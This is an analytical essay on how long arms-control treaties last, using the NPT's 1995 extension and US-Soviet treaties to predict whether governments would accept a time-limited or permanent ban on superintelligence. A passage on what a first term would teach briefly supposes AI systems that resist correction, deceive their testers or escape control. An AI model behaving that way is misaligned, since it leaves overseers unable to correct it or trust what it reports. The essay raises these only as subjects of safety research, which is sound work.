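*Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) describes the 1995 outcome as a "package deal". Along with extending the NPT indefinitely, the parties agreed to strengthen its review process and adopted principles on disarmament. They also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The resolution was a response to the Arab states, seven of which had opposed making the treaty permanent until every state, by which they meant Israel in particular, had joined.

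Learning and pressure seem to explain different parts of the outcome. Learning explains well why hardly anyone wanted the treaty to end. It explains less convincingly why the parties preferred permanence to a series of twenty-five-year terms, which would have kept a treaty that worked and given the non-nuclear states another vote in 2020. That vote was valuable to many of these states because they still did not know whether the nuclear powers would disarm. They gave it up in return for the package, which offered them fairly little because it consisted mostly of promises.

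The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore only partly supports the case for fixed terms. The initial term probably helped bring in Germany and Italy, as the theory predicts. But when it ended, the parties did not change the original division of gains. The term was valuable to doubtful states because it gave them one occasion when the nuclear powers needed their consent.

### The reviews since 1995

Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, said that only history could prove the wisdom of extending the treaty indefinitely, and the record since then has been mixed. Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) quotes him in an assessment from four months after the decision.

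The most recent review failed on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward because he saw no consensus for it. He said a very important reason was a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats, the United States insisted on keeping this language. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities.

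The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. That zone had been part of the 1995 package, so twenty years later the parties were still arguing about what some of them had received in exchange for making the treaty permanent. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them.

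If the parties had chosen a second twenty-five-year term in 1995, they would have had to decide on another extension in 2020, between two failed reviews. The treaty might have survived, since a majority could have extended it without Iran's or Russia's agreement. But states would have used every regional quarrel as leverage in deciding the treaty's future. Because the treaty is now permanent, its obligations stay in force when a review fails. But permanence has also deprived the non-nuclear states of their best means of pressing for disarmament, and the Canadian argument that it would hold the nuclear powers to account now looks weaker.

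The Non-Proliferation Treaty may have lasted because its rules mainly restrain minor powers. *The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions* (Choi, 2021) argues that a security agreement with such rules can survive a shift in the balance of power. The great powers have no reason to overturn rules that leave them free. A superintelligence ban would restrict the most powerful states most heavily, so the treaty's survival is weak evidence of whether those states would tolerate a permanent ban.

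### Seven other weapons treaties

Treaties that restrain great powers are a better test of that. The table compares five agreements between Washington and Moscow with the two worldwide bans on biological and chemical weapons. The terms come from the treaty texts, and the dates in brackets are when each treaty took effect. All seven allow a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

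| Treaty | Term | Notice to withdraw | What it limited | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | 5 years, unless a fuller agreement replaced it | 6 months | Launchers for long-range missiles, at roughly existing numbers | Expired in 1977; both sides said they would go on observing it |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited, with a review every 5 years | 6 months | Missile defences: two sites with 100 launchers each, later one site | United States withdrew in 2002 |
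| INF Treaty (1988) | Unlimited | 6 months | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I (1994) | 15 years, extendable by 5 years at a time | 6 months | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads a side | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2011) | 10 years, extendable by up to 5 | 3 months | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers a side | Extended in 2021; Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |
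| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Unlimited | 3 months | All biological weapons | Still in force; the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a large scale |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Unlimited | 90 days | All chemical weapons | Still in force; members finished destroying declared stocks in 2023, but inspectors found that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining |

New START lapsed in February 2026 without a successor. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members met that spring, an early draft of their final document called directly on the United States and Russia to begin negotiating one. By the end of the talks, the text no longer included that call, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

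The three superpower treaties that capped long-range nuclear weapons had fixed terms, but the ABM and INF treaties, also between the superpowers, had no end date. Koremenos has cited superpower arms control as an example of agreements with fixed terms, which describes only the first three of these treaties.

### Ceilings and bans

The three treaties with fixed terms all set numerical ceilings on weapons that both sides were still improving, while the three that banned a whole class of weapon have unlimited duration. The ABM Treaty is the only exception to this apparent pattern, because it set a ceiling but had no end date.

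This makes sense because a ceiling can become unfair when technology changes. If a treaty allows two states 1,000 missiles each, and one of them learns to fit three warheads on every missile, that state can deploy 3,000 warheads against its rival's 1,000 without breaking the treaty. Negotiators who set a ceiling should therefore expect to revisit the number. A limit of zero missiles would not need adjusting, because the same invention would give neither state an advantage.

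The evidence for the pattern is thin. If the three fixed terms were assigned at random among the seven treaties, all three would go to the four treaties that set ceilings about 11 per cent of the time. The evidence is even weaker than that figure suggests, because SALT I, START I and New START were successive rounds of one negotiation between the same two governments. The table would look the same if those governments had only formed a habit of writing fixed terms for long-range weapons.

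Bans differ from ceilings in other ways that could explain their duration. For example, states may permanently give up only weapons they don't much want. The United States had renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, three years before the convention opened for signature, so a permanent treaty required it to give up little. But low military value can't explain why the Soviet Union signed. It may have signed because it expected to cheat, since the convention had no inspections to prevent cheating.

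The treaties also differ in their number of parties. The biological and chemical conventions were open to every state, so renegotiating them every ten years would have been a heavy burden. This explanation follows the programme's own conjecture that large treaties are less flexible.

Moral stigma may also matter. Governments had already condemned the use of chemical and biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. A state that regards a weapon as disgraceful doesn't want to seem to be waiting for permission to use it, and a ban that expired after ten years might give that impression. Wendt gave the prohibitions on chemical and biological weapons as an example of norms that are hard to reconcile with a wish to stay flexible.

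The INF Treaty helps separate these explanations. It had two original parties, so renegotiation would have been relatively easy. The missiles it banned had great military value, since some of the American ones could reach Soviet targets within minutes. Missiles with a range of 5,000 kilometres were also not seen as more shameful than those with a range of 10,000. Yet the treaty had unlimited duration, and the most obvious remaining explanation is that it banned a whole class of weapon.

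The INF Treaty may also have been made indefinite because its main burden came early. The two sides had three years to destroy their missiles, and they eliminated almost 2,700. A government would be reluctant to do that if the ban might lapse soon afterwards. But START I also required a great deal of destruction and had a fixed term, so early burdens cannot be the whole explanation.

### Two agreements signed on the same day

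The ABM Treaty is the hardest case for the theory of fixed terms because it had an indefinite term, even though it limited defences against ballistic missiles, a technology whose future was very uncertain in 1972. The same two governments signed the SALT I interim agreement on the same day and gave it a five-year term. General features of the governments, such as their caution or their experience with each other, therefore cannot explain the difference.

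The ABM Treaty had an indefinite term and the SALT I Interim Agreement a five-year one, probably because they divided their benefits differently. The ABM Treaty set the same limits for both sides. The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers at unequal numbers, with more for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted this partly because it was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile, which the agreement did not restrict, but nobody could expect that lead to last. The US Senate was uneasy about the unequal numbers and demanded that any later treaty give the two countries equal forces. The five-year term let the United States accept an unequal deal without committing to it indefinitely. This is close to what research on fixed terms would predict, if the uncertainty that matters is about each bargain rather than the technology in general.

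Another explanation is that the negotiators had finished one agreement and not the other. SALT I was "interim" by name, and its text provided for a fuller agreement to replace it. On this view, its term was short because it was a placeholder, and uncertainty about gains mattered little. The two explanations are hard to separate, because disagreement over who would gain was a major reason the negotiators had not finished.

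The American delegation also added its own condition to the permanent ABM Treaty. It declared that if the two sides failed to agree on fuller limits for offensive weapons within five years, this could jeopardise US supreme interests and justify withdrawal. The United States was using the withdrawal clause to claim some of the protection of a fixed term. Five years later there was no such agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

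### How the ABM and INF treaties ended

The ABM Treaty was in force for almost thirty years and the INF Treaty for thirty-one, about twice as long as either START I or New START. The series of fixed-term ceilings covered a longer period, from 1972 to 2026, but no treaty limiting long-range weapons was in force from 1977, when SALT I expired, until 1994. The two governments signed one in 1979, but the United States never ratified it.

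The ABM Treaty's lack of an end date probably helped it survive the 1980s. If it had run for five years at a time like SALT I, it would have come up for renewal in 1982 and 1987, when Ronald Reagan was president. Reagan wanted space-based defences of a kind the treaty prohibited. His administration claimed in 1985 that a looser reading of the text would allow it to develop and test them, but it did not withdraw. It might well have let an expiring treaty lapse, since that would have required no public act of withdrawal.

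George W. Bush did withdraw, giving notice in December 2001. He argued that the main danger now came from terrorists and from smaller states acquiring missiles, and that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against them. This is the kind of outside shock that the insurance model describes. If the treaty had run for fifteen-year terms, the second would have ended in October 2002, four months after the withdrawal took effect.

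The day after the withdrawal, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never come into force and would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Governments that had accepted limits on offensive weapons because defences were also limited had good reason to reconsider once the limits on defences ended.

The INF Treaty ended differently, after it had become less attractive to both of its original parties as other countries armed. By 2007 Vladimir Putin was complaining that other countries were acquiring missiles that the treaty denied to Russia, and Americans later made a similar complaint about China. The ban was even-handed between the two parties, and agreeing on zero had protected them from changes in missile technology, but not from the arming of countries outside the treaty.

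From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, which Russia denied. If the accusation was true, Russia preferred breaking the treaty in secret to leaving it on six months' notice. Leaving would have freed the United States to deploy the same kind of missile, whereas cheating in secret left the United States bound until it chose to withdraw. An expiry date would also have released both sides, so it would not have helped a party that wanted to free only itself. It would at least have obliged Moscow and Washington to negotiate openly over China and other countries that had since acquired such missiles, although they might have failed to agree and lost the treaty sooner.

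## How uncertain states are about who gains from restraint on AI

Governments negotiating a ban on superintelligence would know less about what they were giving up than Washington and Moscow did when they negotiated over missiles, which they could at least count. Nobody has built superintelligence, and governments would not know who would build it first without a ban, what it would be worth, how likely it would be to end in catastrophe, or who could cheat on the ban.

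Only some of these unknowns support a fixed term. The theory concerns uncertainty about how gains will be distributed, which includes doubt about who would win the race and how much winning is worth. The risk of catastrophe mainly affects how much states gain in total from a ban, because a catastrophe would harm winner and loser alike. Doubt about cheating is uncertainty about behaviour, which states usually address through inspection.

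### Who would win, and what

The United States leads in AI by most public measures. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people judge models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The best American model beat the best Chinese one by 9.26 per cent in January 2024, but by only 1.70 per cent in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months.

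A government can't work out its chance of reaching superintelligence first from a lead of seven months. A small lead could grow quickly if AI systems take over much of the research, but the follower would have time to catch up if progress stalled on a hard problem. A rival might also steal the leader's model. Companies don't release everything they build, so outsiders can't be sure how far ahead anyone is.

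Official statements show what governments want more clearly than what they expect. The American and Chinese governments both have reasons to sound more confident, or more cooperative, than they are. The Trump administration's AI plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), describes a race for "global dominance" that the United States must win. It claims that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI and warned against letting the technology become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

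How much winning would be worth is at least as unclear as who would win. A country that came second might lose little if it could copy superintelligence within a year, but it might lose its independence if the first country to have it could stop others from ever catching up. Koremenos's simulations use symmetrical gains and losses, but *Loosening the Ties that Bind* notes that the model also allows lopsided ones, such as a small chance of a ruinous loss.

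### A leader that expects to win

A government that is sure of its lead in AI would expect to lose from a ban. This is a distribution problem, and an end date wouldn't help much because it protects states from losses they don't foresee. Koremenos and colleagues suggest that states can also deal with distribution problems by changing who belongs to an agreement or by widening its scope, for example by adding a concession on another issue. They don't say when states will choose one remedy over another. It's hard to think of a concession as valuable as superintelligence, but a leading state that doubted it could keep its advantage for long might accept a less valuable one.

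A fixed term would be weak insurance for such a leader. Suppose a ban stops every country at the level the leader has already reached, and the follower is seven months behind. The follower may keep working until it reaches that level, so the lead could be gone within a year, whether the ban lasts ten years or for ever. When a ten-year ban expires, the leader gets back its right to race but not its head start, though it might still have other advantages, such as more chips.

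The available evidence doesn't justify anyone being this confident. But governments may be overconfident anyway, and the learning model assumes that states start with the same beliefs about what they don't know. If American officials put their country's chance of winning at 70 per cent, and Chinese officials think the same of theirs, at least one side is wrong. Yet both will think that a ban would deny them a likely win.

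An end date can't correct such a disagreement. The two sides could compare evidence, but each would have to reveal how far its best projects had got, which it might not want its rival to know. The same private confidence would also undermine the veil of uncertainty.

### When everyone fears catastrophe

If every government were certain that superintelligence would end in catastrophe, it would hardly matter which was ahead in the race to build it. The winner would fare as badly as the losers, so all of them would gain from a ban.

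Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some experts considered a loss of human control over AI implausible while others considered it likely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more.

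An example with invented numbers shows how much a difference of this size could matter. Suppose two states are racing. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 10 units and the loser loses 10. A catastrophe costs each of them 100. A ban that everyone obeys removes both the prize and the danger, so its average value to each state is as follows:

| Chance of catastrophe | Value of the ban to the state that would have won | Value of the ban to the state that would have lost |
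|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | 10 |
| 5% | −4.5 | 14.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 19 |
| 50% | 45 | 55 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

The would-be winner gains from the ban once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 9 per cent. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, that threshold would fall to about 1 per cent. So even a government certain of winning the race might want a ban if it took a fairly small chance of disaster seriously.

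The difference between the two states shrinks much more slowly. It is 20 units when there is no danger, 18 when the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and 10 when the chance is 50 per cent. Fear of catastrophe can therefore make governments willing to sign a ban long before it makes them stop caring who gains more. At 10 per cent, a leader that gains 1 unit while its rival gains 19 has good reason to haggle. But signing would leave neither state worse off, so they would have less need for the protection of an end date.

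This differs from the learning model, which assumes that the total gain from a treaty is known and only its division is uncertain. Koremenos says this assumption can be relaxed without changing the model's predictions. She left out uncertainty about the total gain partly because she could think of only one field, the environment, where it might determine whether states could cooperate at all. AI looks like another, because a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and one that puts it at 20 per cent disagree about whether there is anything to gain, as well as about how to share it.

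### Who could cheat

Who gains from a ban may also depend on who can cheat. A ban is worth little to a state whose rivals can evade it, and some governments may be able to evade it more easily than others. A secretive state may find it easier to hide a project than a country with a free press, and a country with more data centres has more places to hide one.

Koremenos and colleagues argue that much of what scholars call an enforcement problem is a problem of information. They predicted that governments would centralise tasks such as collecting information when they can't see what a rival is doing. Two of their case studies supported this prediction, and a third gave some evidence against it.

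Inspectors enforcing an AI ban will sometimes raise false alarms, because a data centre doing permitted work might look from the outside much like one training a forbidden model. Morrow's study of prisoner-of-war treaties found that responsibility for violations was so hard to establish that strict enforcement would have had armies retaliating for abuses that never happened. The treaties therefore had to let some apparent violations go unpunished. That leniency would be more dangerous in an AI ban, because one successful attempt to build superintelligence could defeat the ban's purpose, whereas the rules on prisoners can survive many breaches.

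### What a first term would teach

After ten years of a ban, governments would know roughly what it had cost their technology companies, whether inspectors had got the access they needed, and whether researchers had moved to countries outside the ban. They would have some idea whether their rivals were complying, though a well-hidden project would look the same as compliance.

Even with a ban on superintelligence in place, states would not know what the forgone systems would have done or who would have built them, because they could find out only by building the systems, which the ban would forbid. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could at least observe trade in civilian nuclear technology continuing under their treaty.

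In the earlier example of two states dividing 10 units, a signal that is right only half the time makes a reset worthless in the learning model. The reset keeps its value in the insurance model, because there it responds to outside events that both states can see. For AI, such events might include a new chip industry in one country, or a discovery that lets developers train powerful models with far fewer chips. Governments could see that either event had changed their prospects in the next race without knowing who would have won the old one.

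States could also learn from whatever AI the ban still permitted. Safety researchers could study whether weaker systems resist correction, deceive the people testing them, or are easy to control, and why. Economists could measure which countries and industries gained most from ordinary AI, which would give some indication of what stronger systems might be worth.

Most of this evidence would help governments judge the danger, and so the total gain from the ban, but not who would have won without it. If weaker systems kept escaping control, governments would move down the table above, towards the rows where both sides gain a lot, and renewing the ban should be easier. If researchers found a reliable way to make AI systems safe, governments would move up the table, and the likely winner would want the ban to end, which could restart the dispute over who gains.

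Results from weaker systems may also not carry over, since a method that controls a system less capable than its operators might fail on one that is far more capable. Testing the method on stronger systems would give better evidence but would bring the tests closer to what the ban prohibits. Governments would have to decide how much testing they could safely allow before knowing the results.

### Whether a new negotiation could restore the balance

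In the 2001 model, renegotiation restores the original division only because bargaining power stays the same. Koremenos assumes constant power partly because theories of bargaining are fragile. She notes that some of Fearon's results disappear if the states exchange offers instead of waiting for each other to give in. She also says that shifts in power would move the point at which states switch to a fixed term, but would not change the direction of her results. Where two states have many agreements, one may gain from some and the other from others, so the effects on their relative power roughly cancel out.

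No set of agreements on trade or fisheries would make up for losing a decisive military advantage. The point about the direction of the results may well hold, but it gives fixed terms limited support. Cautious states will choose renegotiation less often when it can't fully correct a bad division of gains, and a fixed term helps the loser less as the treaty shifts more power.

Bargaining power could shift even if nobody broke the rules or kept forbidden facilities ready. A country that spent ten years of a ban building power stations and chip factories for permitted uses might demand a concession in return for renewing the ban.

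A state that expects to grow stronger has reason to resist a treaty that is hard to leave, as the African coffee exporters had. In his 2010 article *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, the legal scholar Timothy Meyer explains how such expectations affect a treaty before states sign it.

Suppose two states will share 10 units a year for twenty years (the numbers are again invented, and ignore any preference for earlier gains). The rising state can get only 4 units a year now but expects to be able to demand 6 after five years. If the terms are fixed for the whole period, it receives 80 units. If the states renegotiate after five years, it receives 4 units a year for five years and 6 for fifteen, or 110 in total. Because it would receive 30 fewer units under fixed terms, it will want at least 5.5 units a year from the start to accept them. At 5.5, its partner would receive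 90 units, the same as with renegotiation. Fixed terms can therefore benefit both states only if they bring other gains, such as avoiding the expense of new talks or encouraging investment.

Meyer argues that a rising state will often demand either a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out, through a withdrawal clause, an end date, or an agreement that isn't legally binding. He uses this to explain why weak agreements often become more constraining, and why multilateral agreements are more likely than bilateral ones to be easy to leave. A plausible reason for the second pattern is that a larger group of states is more likely to include at least one that expects to rise.

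It is unclear which country would play that part in an AI ban. China has been catching up in AI models and could reasonably expect to bargain from a stronger position in ten years. The United States could reasonably expect its lead in advanced chips to give it an advantage later. If both expect their position to improve, both will resist a treaty that is hard to leave. They can't both be right about their relative position, but the treaty has to be acceptable to both given what they expect when they sign.

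Meyer's argument also implies that a leading country that fears being overtaken should want terms that are hard to change, because it will never have a better chance to set them. Such a country might prefer an indefinite ban to a temporary one, which would let it race again only after its rivals had caught up. Whether a leading country opposes a permanent ban therefore depends largely on whether it expects its lead to last.

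Governments may also want different things by the time they negotiate again. Wendt argues in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001) that institutions change the people who later redesign them. He suggests that NATO's members may have joined for their own security but arguably came to value the alliance for its own sake. Ten years of a ban could have a similar effect if the companies most eager to build superintelligence had moved into other work and officials had built careers on making the ban succeed. A government could also come to resent a restriction it had never really accepted. The models assume fixed preferences, so they can't be used to predict which would happen.

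### Odds that nobody knows

The table above assumes that governments know the chance of catastrophe. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called such cases risk, and distinguished them from uncertainty, where people can't put reliable numbers on what might happen. In an *Introduction* to the subject, the political scientist Peter Katzenstein likewise reserves "risk" for events that we know well, or can judge confidently, and whose probabilities we can calculate. An insurer can estimate how many sixty-year-olds will die next year because it has records of millions of them, but there are no records of past superintelligences from which to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

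Wendt objects that the rational design framework analyses only what Knight called risk, where the odds are known, and Koremenos says as much in a footnote to her own model. A government that doesn't know the odds can't calculate which choice is best, so Wendt cites Heiner's argument for following a simple rule.

The objection applies strongly to AI. In the table, raising the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 10 per cent reverses the would-be winner's interest in a ban. Some of the surveyed researchers gave estimates below the point where that interest reverses, and others gave estimates above it. A government could average their answers, but it wouldn't learn from the average whether any of them had good grounds for their estimate. New advisers with a different estimate could reverse the policy without having learned anything about superintelligence.

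Wendt also questions whether states always decide by adding up gains and losses. He cites the political scientist Nina Tannenwald's work on the "nuclear taboo", which suggests that American leaders refrained from using nuclear weapons on moral grounds even when, as in Vietnam, military considerations favoured using them. If governments came to see building superintelligence as unacceptable, they would care less about who would have won the race. They don't seem to see it that way now. The White House plan treats leadership in AI as a prize, and Li's proposal was about sharing the benefits.

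Koremenos and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out genuine uncertainty. First, they had concentrated on problems that rational-choice theory already had tools for, and thought it would be worse to neglect those because of others they couldn't yet solve. Second, they argue that states do not create extensive institutions "in the dark", and give global warming as their example. The first years of those talks were mostly about reaching a shared understanding of the problem, and progress on institutions depended closely on reaching it. They admit that how governments come to share an understanding may lie partly outside their theory.

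The theory can accommodate the global warming example, but only by applying to fewer cases. This implies that fixed terms become useful once governments roughly agree on what could happen and how likely it is. The *International AI Safety Report*, with advisers nominated by some thirty countries, including the United States and China, is an attempt to build that agreement. In 2025 it still recorded deep disagreement about loss of control. Waiting for a shared understanding before negotiating a ban would help governments judge its terms, but AI development would continue in the meantime.

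States can make simpler promises while they know very little. Koremenos and colleagues mention the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as an institution built around rigid promises. It forbids nuclear weapons in orbit and has no end date, and governments signed it two years before anyone walked on the Moon. But it created no inspection body. A ban on superintelligence would need inspectors and a shared definition of the systems they were looking for, and governments could hardly agree on either before agreeing on what they feared.

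## What the findings predict about acceptance of an open-ended ban

Published proposals for restraining AI range from a delay of a year or two to a treaty with no end date. Most base their length on an estimate of how much time people need to make superintelligence safe. Governments would also consider what they might lose in the meantime, so they may not agree to the length that seems safest.

### How long the proposals would last

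The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments prevent it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes unlimited duration and cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for it. A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice.

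But under the draft treaty, withdrawing wouldn't free a state to build superintelligence. The drafters write that no state, inside the treaty or outside it, "can be allowed to create ASI" (artificial superintelligence). MIRI's summary of the draft (2026) lists sanctions and asset restrictions among the steps states might take to stop others. The drafters also want barriers to withdrawal, because one state's departure could start a race.

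That makes the exit much less useful as insurance. In the earlier examples, a state that left a bad treaty regained whatever it could have had outside it, but a state that left this one to resume AI development would face penalties.

MIRI's researchers expect the restrictions to end some day. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that their conditions for lifting them include a consensus that there are working methods for aligning superintelligence (making it pursue the goals its makers intend), strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) presented the draft at a conference, they conceded that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

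The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, similarly called for a prohibition with no set number of years. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

ControlAI, a campaign group, aimed to prevent superintelligence for a set number of years. A Longterm Wiki critique of its plan, *A Narrow Path*, gives the period as 20 years, and the critics doubted that even their own improvements to the plan would guarantee this. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had earlier co-written *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that let a state withdraw on six months' notice under the "extraordinary events" formula common in arms control treaties.

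Finke gives more thought than the campaigners to what governments would accept. He imagines NATO's members and China capping the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. The treaty would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. Finke leaves the conditions for later because nobody yet knows which ones would be adequate, and because a period under the cap would show its effect on safety research.

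He also recommends a notice period of only four months, a third of MIRI's, in case a country outside the treaty suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. Builders have completed a large AI data centre in about four months, so the parties would need to be free to respond in about that time. MIRI's longer notice gives the remaining states more time to change the departing state's mind or prepare for its exit.

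Several researchers favor a period of about ten years. In October 2026, William Fithian, Wesley Holliday and more than two dozen colleagues proposed a stop on training the most advanced models, which Fithian and Holliday describe as "temporary but durable" in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Chipmakers would switch from chips that can train such models to chips that can only run existing ones. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors want to spread development over many years, "maybe a decade or so", to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

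Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes the shortest delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls for slowing AI progress without halting it. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, because safety researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise.

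Amodei does propose a fixed waiting period before a new model may help build its successor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days, and he wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause at once and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

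### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

By early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had publicly proposed how long any limit on AI development should last. In September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this.

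Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and also that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. The second remark implies that the winner would take most of the gains, which is hard to reconcile with giving up the contest permanently.

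The United States and China have recently favoured short terms. Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, and they extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The reanalysis of bilateral treaties found that states with more agreements behind them were more likely to choose a fixed term, so this history makes another fixed term slightly more likely.

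China's main objection so far is about its position relative to the United States. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep restrictions on chip exports during a slowdown so that China can't overtake.

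Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this would lose much more from a permanent agreement that kept it behind than from one that stopped both countries at the same level.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to equal limits on missile defences for an unlimited duration, but to unequal limits on launchers for only five years. By analogy, China would accept a slowdown that preserved the American lead only if the term were short, but might accept an equal ceiling without that condition. The United States would have more reason than China to refuse an equal ceiling, because it would let China close the gap.

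### When governments would accept each kind of term

The research predicts that if a ban had no exit, some of the governments it needs would refuse to sign or would negotiate for years. This assumes that they are cautious, think they might lose heavily, and take the promise seriously. A government that expected to cheat would care much less about an exit, so if governments quickly accepted an irrevocable ban, it could be a sign that some of them expect to cheat.

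Finke assumes that no state could physically shut down another's AI development, so a party that broke the agreement would lose mainly its reputation. Under those conditions, he thinks a treaty that restricted withdrawal too tightly would make violations more likely.

A fixed first term should appeal to governments that are uncertain about their gains and expect to learn something useful before the term ends. A ban on superintelligence may not meet the second condition. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against smaller first steps because the situation may not get much clearer before it is too late. If that is right, governments would be about as uncertain at the end of a fixed term as at the start.

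Finke is more hopeful, but he expects states to learn how safety research fares under the cap, not who would have won the race. His plan is therefore better suited to deciding whether to relax the restrictions than to compensating a party that has lost out because of them.

A treaty is likely to have indefinite duration with a right to withdraw if it has many parties and is hard to renegotiate. A worldwide ban would have many parties, but few of them could build superintelligence. If the United States and China agreed on the limits before other countries joined, renegotiation could be nearly as manageable as in a bilateral treaty. Finke suggests a version of this, in which the consent of a chosen group of signatories would be enough to move the agreement to its next phase. That would make renewal easier but would leave the other members with less protection.

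The prediction also depends on governments having an exit they could use in practice. Cautious governments might see the withdrawal article in MIRI's draft as little better than no exit, because they could face sanctions if they withdrew and resumed the work. In that case, the prediction of refusal or delay applies to MIRI's draft too.

Governments are most likely to accept an indefinite ban if they share a fear of catastrophe. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If every government capable of building superintelligence believed it would wipe out humanity, none would want the ban to have an end date. Each government would also need to know that the others believed this, or it might suspect them of signing to slow down its AI development.

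That belief is not widespread among governments now. Finke assumes that the signatories would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He supports this with a statement signed by leading AI figures from both countries, but they don't decide national policy. VOA quotes Trump calling superintelligence "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". Even fear on the scale of the 1960s might not be enough, since governments that had lived through the Cuban missile crisis still insisted on a twenty-five-year first term for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

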